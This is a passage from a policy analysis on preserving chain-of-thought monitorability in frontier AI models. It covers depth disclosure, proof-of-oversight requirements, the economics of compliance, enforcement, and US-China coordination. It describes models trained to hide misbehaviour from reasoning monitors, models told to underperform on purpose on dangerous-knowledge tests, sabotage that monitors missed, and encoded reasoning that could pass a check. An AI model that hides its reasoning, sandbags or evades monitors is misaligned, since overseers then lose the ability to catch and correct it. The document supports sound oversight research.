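The evidence would ideally include stress tests, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning. Testers would first ask the model to do this, then refine the prompt, and then train the model to evade the monitor. Training matters because a model that is only asked to hide its misbehavior might deliberately do it badly.

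Redwood Research thinks outsiders could verify depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving staff a way to report false figures. This would suit arrangements like METR's at Anthropic, which exclude architecture. But interviews are fairly weak evidence for a specific figure, especially if staff worry about what they are allowed to tell an auditor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a free program that may be a better method. It calculates an upper limit on depth from a model's code in a few seconds. An auditor could run it inside the laboratory and take away only the result, though someone would first have to extend it to cover any unusual operations. Its figures for Google's Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than those from careful calculation by hand, so all laboratories would need to use the same method. Redwood also suggests reporting depth as a multiple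 of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way.

These rules cover prototypes, so they would have shown how much deeper Astra was than Sol, possibly months before Astra's release. Outside experts could also have checked OpenAI's claim about what caused the higher controllability. But disclosure alone probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. OpenAI published its unflattering results and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough. Each company would also write its own policy on architecture, so one could accept a loss of monitorability that another would reject.

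### Requiring proof

The strictest option is to require a laboratory to show that people can oversee a new model at least as well as an earlier one before it uses the new model widely. Unlike a cap on depth, this would leave the laboratory free to choose how to meet the requirement. OpenAI points out that monitoring doesn't have to rely on the chain of thought, and is looking at monitors that read a model's internal activity and at models that confess to misbehaviour. If one of these made up for the missing written reasoning, even a deep model could meet the requirement.

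The requirement should apply to every frontier model. If it applied only to new architectures, OpenAI could have argued that Astra was exempt, or that its design had nothing to do with the decline. A laboratory could still use depth to decide how thorough the tests should be, since hidden reasoning is more likely in a much deeper model.

Astra would have failed a test of its chain of thought alone. It is less clear whether OpenAI's whole monitoring system would have failed too. In a sabotage test, a specialised monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught almost all the sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well because it sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, the level at which the security team is paged. In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors that saw the full record also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI would probably have had to improve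 its monitors or restrict Astra before releasing it.

OpenAI might have replied that Astra's better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring. This argument has some merit, since a model that never attacks anything needs less monitoring. But a standard should accept it only if the evidence of good behaviour doesn't depend on the chain of thought. The test with the forbidden shortcut would qualify, unlike the simulation of coding tasks.

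A comparison with the previous model isn't enough either. When testers told Astra and Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the underperformance from either model. Astra was no worse than Sol, so it would have passed a purely relative test. The standard also needs an absolute minimum, like the 90% detection rate in the example protocol.

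"At least as well" has to include a margin, because no test is exact. Suppose a monitor catches 92% of 200 cases with the old model and 90% of 200 with the new one. The true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4. With 2,000 cases per model, the range narrows to a loss of roughly 0 to 4 points. Each new model should be compared with the same older model, because if each could be 3 points worse than the last, five generations could lose 15 points without any of them failing.

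OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations, but it has not said what the limit is. A proof requirement would make the limit public and apply it to OpenAI's rivals too.

The main weakness of this approach is that a laboratory would learn the result only after paying for most of the training. By then it would have a strong incentive to dispute the tests or ask for an exception. Redwood notes that it is cheaper to abandon a design early in research. A laboratory could therefore declare a model's planned depth before training and, if it was unusually high, test a small prototype before building the full model. This would catch some problems early but could not replace the final test, since Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training and a prototype might not have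 shown it.

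## Why would a laboratory comply if its rivals might not?

Keeping a model easy to monitor may make it slower, more expensive or less capable. Researchers call this disadvantage the monitorability tax. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, September 2025) describes the coordination problem it creates. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer may fear that a rival that doesn't will overtake it.

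### How large is the tax?

The best measurements of this tax come from OpenAI's comparison of small models that reasoned for longer with large ones that reasoned briefly. Using the small models' extra computing power to let a large model reason for longer would have produced a slightly more capable but less monitorable system. The tax is therefore partly extra computing power and partly lost capability. OpenAI gave no single figure for it, left out the extra time users would have to wait, and measured capability only in maths, science and coding.

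Running the monitors costs money too, about 20% in extra computing at OpenAI by one estimate. A laboratory recovers some of this cost, because it will probably find faulty training tasks sooner if it can read its models' reasoning.

The tax could be far larger if latent reasoning turns out to work well. One of the policy paper's authors informally asked technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient latent-reasoning models would be by the time AI could do most intellectual work as well as people. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, the author's forum post, reports a median guess of ten times, with huge variation. At that ratio, a job that cost $1 with hidden reasoning would cost $10 with written reasoning. Nobody can check the guess until somebody builds a latent-reasoning model that beats the best ordinary ones.

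### A two-laboratory example

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models monitorable. Each outcome below has two invented scores, first A's and then B's, which count both profit and safety.

| | B keeps its models monitorable | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its models monitorable** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by complying. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by complying. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so both defect and get 2, although each would get 3 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions don't remove it, because the scores already include the value each laboratory places on safety.

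Inspections and penalties can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that an inspector catches a defector, and *F* the penalty. Defecting gains a laboratory 1 whatever its rival does, but now costs it *pF* on average. Complying is at least as good when

$$pF \ge 1$$

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that makes complying pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Verification and sanctions can therefore substitute for each other. A regulator that doubles its chance of catching a defector can halve the penalty. If defecting gained a laboratory one point in the table, and that point were worth $1 billion, a 25% chance of detection would require a $4 billion penalty. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small even if detection were certain. The required penalty also rises with the tax. If defecting gained the laboratory 3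 points instead of 1, the same 25% chance would require a $12 billion penalty.

There are limits to how far penalties can make up for weak verification. A company can't pay more than it has, and officials may hesitate to ruin a large employer. Tests also make mistakes, so an honest laboratory faces some chance, *q*, of a wrongful penalty. Complying then pays only when

$$(p-q)F \ge 1$$

If the test has a 25% chance of catching a defector and a 5% chance of wrongly punishing an honest laboratory, the penalty must be at least 5 points to deter defection. If the chance of wrongful punishment is 20%, the penalty must be at least 20 points. An honest laboratory would then lose 4 points on average, more than the 3 it gets from complying, so no sensible laboratory would join. Spending money on a more accurate test may therefore increase compliance more than raising the penalty.

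Laboratories could also punish each other without a regulator, because they release models repeatedly. Suppose two laboratories release models indefinitely, each values the next release at 80% of the current one, and each abandons monitorability once it notices that the other has. A defector gains 1 point per release until its rival notices, then loses 1 point per release. If the rival notices after three releases, the defector gains 2.44 points and loses 2.56 after discounting, so it ends up slightly worse off. If the rival takes four releases to notice, the gain is 2.95 and the loss is 2.05, so the defector ends up better off.

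It matters a great deal how quickly laboratories detect a rival's violation, and they may learn of it late if they have to wait for the finished model. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and how many researchers they devote to designs that could hide reasoning, which would give rivals a much earlier warning. But retaliation is a poor enforcement method for everyone else, because it leaves two laboratories with models that are hard to monitor instead of one.

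### Which policy suits which tax?

Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. They argue that the right choice depends on how the tax compares with the benefit to society of keeping models monitorable.

A voluntary agreement is worth trying while the tax is small. If a laboratory gained only 0.1 points by defecting and had a 25% chance of being caught, a penalty of 0.4 points would offset the gain on average, and bad publicity might be a large enough penalty. A voluntary agreement is also the quickest kind to change if it turns out to be a mistake.

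As the tax grows, more companies will refuse to sign or will quietly stop complying, so domestic law becomes more useful. A government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought. The law would bind even companies that never wanted an agreement, which matters if the tax becomes so large that every laboratory would prefer that none complied. In the example, this would happen if both got 3.5 points when neither complied. They would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, but the public might still want the rule.

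Domestic law works less well when complying puts laboratories at such a disadvantage that research could move abroad or foreign companies could pull ahead. Governments might then need an international agreement. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes this as difficult but possible if the United States and China both came to see monitoring as essential to safety and in their own interest.

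At some point, none of the three would hold. The same author guesses that latent reasoning will "probably just win out" if the efficiency penalty is more than about threefold. The median guess for the penalty is tenfold, so if both numbers are right, agreements can only delay the switch to latent reasoning. Both numbers are uncertain, though, and the tenfold guess is about future systems. A government could reasonably require monitorability while the penalty is low and reconsider if it rises.

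Delaney and colleagues also recommend some steps that make sense whatever the size of the tax. Developers should publish monitorability results with their models, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the designs that may replace today's. The largest developers have partly done the first.

Researchers could also reduce the tax itself. One idea in the forum post is to reword a model's chain of thought during training, so that the model can't learn to rely on phrases that only it understands. The post also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek worked hard to make the reasoning of its R1 model readable, which suggests that developers can influence readability. In the two-laboratory example, halving the gain from defecting would halve the necessary penalty. A lower tax would also help with laboratories outside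 any agreement, which can't be fined.

### Other ways to change the incentives

**Reputation.** Davies and Bearman argue that if every developer published the same indicators, each could see that its rivals were accepting the tax too. Publication also exposes a company to criticism. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor drew considerable scrutiny, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, but OpenAI released the model anyway. A voluntary system also puts the most pressure on companies that report their results honestly, because a laboratory that never runs the tests has nothing to disclose. Reputational pressure would probably work better if disclosure were compulsory.

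A government could buy only models that reach a minimum level of monitorability, as the forum post suggests. This is easier than passing a new law, and the US government already requires its cloud suppliers to meet a common security standard.

The effect depends on how much the contracts are worth. Say a laboratory would lose contracts worth *R* if an inspector caught it defecting. Complying then pays when

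$$p(F+R) \ge 1$$

With a 25% chance of detection, contracts worth 1 point would reduce the necessary fine from 4 to 3. The contracts work better against a laboratory that openly refuses to comply. It would lose them for certain, so contracts worth 1 point would be enough without any fine.

A purchasing rule has to cover the whole company, including its internal models. Otherwise a laboratory could sell the government a monitorable model and use a less monitorable one for its own research.

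An insurer could charge more to cover agents whose reasoning it can't check. A laboratory would pay the extra premium every year whether or not anything went wrong, so an extra premium worth 1 point would cancel the gain from defecting. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect properly, since it would pay for any damage.

Insurers would struggle to cover AI laboratories because they have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and the worst accidents could cost more than insurers could pay. Laboratories might also go uninsured unless a law required cover. There is a precedent in US nuclear power, where federal law has since 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped what the industry must pay after an accident. The cap makes the risk insurable, but somebody else has to bear any losses above it.

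**Liability protection.** A law could give laboratories that meet the standard a defence against some lawsuits. Like *R* above, this is a reward that a laboratory would lose if an inspector found it breaking the rules. It might be worth a lot to companies that expect more cases like California's against OpenAI. But if the standard were weak, victims could lose their right to compensation in return for very little safety. Courts should therefore be able to reject the defence, and a laboratory that lied to its auditor shouldn't be able to use it.

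Restricting access to chips is probably the most powerful way to make a laboratory comply, because it can't train a frontier model without them. Governments already restrict access for other reasons. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A safety rule could require an audit before a laboratory bought or rented a large number of chips.

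Such a penalty could deter violations even when the chance of detection was low, but officials may be reluctant to use it. Cutting off a major laboratory would interrupt services that businesses and perhaps the government depend on. Refusing it additional chips would be a more believable threat, though it would have less effect on a company that already owns many chips, at least until it needed to replace them.

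A laboratory might try to avoid an American standard by building elsewhere. President Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, the policy would make this harder, though AI safety was not his aim.

### Laboratories outside the agreement

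A standard can fail even if all its members comply, because a developer that never joined may take their customers. One protection is an agreement that takes effect only once enough laboratories have signed. No signatory would then bear the burden of complying alone, although each could still be tempted to cheat later. But if the agreement needed every laboratory's signature, any one of them could block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has this problem, because it can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several never have.

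It would be better for the standard to take effect once most frontier laboratories have joined, and to use benefits such as contracts and liability protection to attract the rest. Members might also want a right to relax their own rules if an outsider overtook them. That would make joining less risky, but an outsider could then end the whole arrangement by ignoring the standard. As a compromise, members could ask the standards body for a limited exemption by showing evidence that the outsider's advantage came from models that are harder to monitor.

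Small developers far behind the frontier matter less because they can't take much business from the leaders. Exempting them would avoid most of the cost to start-ups, but they should have to join as they approach the frontier.

Open models need different rules. A user who runs one on private machines can leave out the monitor or retrain the model to write misleading reasoning. The developer can't prevent this or recall the copies, and a later fine wouldn't undo the release, so the rules should apply before the model is published. Testers could check how much a small amount of retraining damages the model's monitorability, and the developer would have to consider the result when deciding whether to publish.

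After a developer publishes a model's weights, a monitoring rule can bind only those a government can find, such as cloud companies and large businesses that run agents, and would miss many individuals. But the developer can still monitor its own internal agents, so publishing the weights is no reason to exempt it from the rest of the standard. Open models also have an advantage for verification, because outsiders can read their complete reasoning and examine their architecture without permission.

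Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If one of them adopted a design with much more hidden reasoning, foreign researchers could detect the change after release. But they would learn nothing about models the developer kept private, and detection alone wouldn't give the US government any power to punish the developer.

In late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

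On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

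As of early December, the two governments had announced no requirement for laboratories to monitor their models, and no inspections or penalties. An exchange on testing could still be a useful start, because the two countries can't verify a shared limit until they agree on how to measure it. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

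Verification would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They would need special hardware in the data centres and a jointly trusted facility for checking each other's work. Scher and Thiergart warn that either country might see an advantage in cheating in the meantime.

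Chinese competition is a stronger argument against a safety standard when the standard is more expensive. If monitorability added 10% to a laboratory's computing costs, a rival's refusal to adopt it would rarely decide who led the field. It might if monitorability raised those costs tenfold. Chinese laboratories could also be more tempted to refuse, because a laboratory that is short of advanced chips benefits more from a design that needs less computing.

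### The case against an early standard

Researchers are still changing their minds about what to measure, so a standard written now could require the wrong thing. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) acknowledges that premature rules, and even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress.

A bad measure of monitorability could err in both directions. Schulz argues in *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases* that some proposed measures can't detect encoded reasoning, so a model that hid its plans this way could pass. Another model might fail because it invents poor reasons for ordinary answers, even though it couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing out a readable plan.

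The method may also be useful only for a limited time. Korbak and colleagues present it as a way to improve safety in the medium term and say it might not work for systems far more capable than people. If an old rule still required the method, a laboratory might spend less on the methods that should replace it.

An early standard could also favour incumbents, as smaller companies fear SAFA would. If the largest laboratories turned their current practice into the minimum, a newcomer with a cheaper and equally safe method would first have to show that it was safe. Letting developers meet the same detection rate by any method would reduce this problem, as would publicly funded tests that were free for small companies.

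The most worrying objection is that a standard could backfire. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* raises the concern that laboratories might hold back from latent reasoning for a few years and then abandon the agreement all at once. They would pour computing power into the previously banned designs, and capabilities could jump suddenly. Without a ban, for example, a tenfold efficiency gain might arrive over five years, at about 58% a year, giving overseers some time to adapt. If a ban lasted five years and then collapsed, much of the same gain might arrive within months.

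The author is undecided but still leans towards trying to preserve written reasoning, though it now seems "less of a clear win" than when work on the policy paper began. A few extra years would let researchers study models they understand better and use those models for important safety research. The standard could also make the jump smaller by allowing new designs gradually, as developers showed that people could monitor them. Small, declared experiments would let researchers practise on these designs before they came into wide use.

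Waiting for mature risk management also has risks. Karnofsky points out that it could take decades, while companies are releasing AI products now. He would rather developers adopt rough safety commitments early and improve them often, as they do with their products. Critics could then judge the commitments by how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the open questions listed in them.

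This approach works best when an outside body, rather than the laboratory, controls revisions and bases them on evidence. That body could give each pass mark an expiry date, perhaps 18 months after adoption, and publish its reasons for renewing or changing it. Rules about keeping records could last longer because they would be useful with any monitoring method.

Participants in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* disagree about when to restrict latent reasoning, which they call neuralese. One thinks it will be easier to make a laboratory drop a design once there is clear evidence that the design harms monitoring. Another replies that this evidence may come too late, after the laboratory has paid for the training. A new design might also make little difference at first but speed up the growth of hidden reasoning over several generations of models, and the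 laboratory could already depend on the design by the time anyone noticed.

Astra's release somewhat supports acting earlier, but an early ban on certain designs would have helped only if the model's architecture caused the problem.
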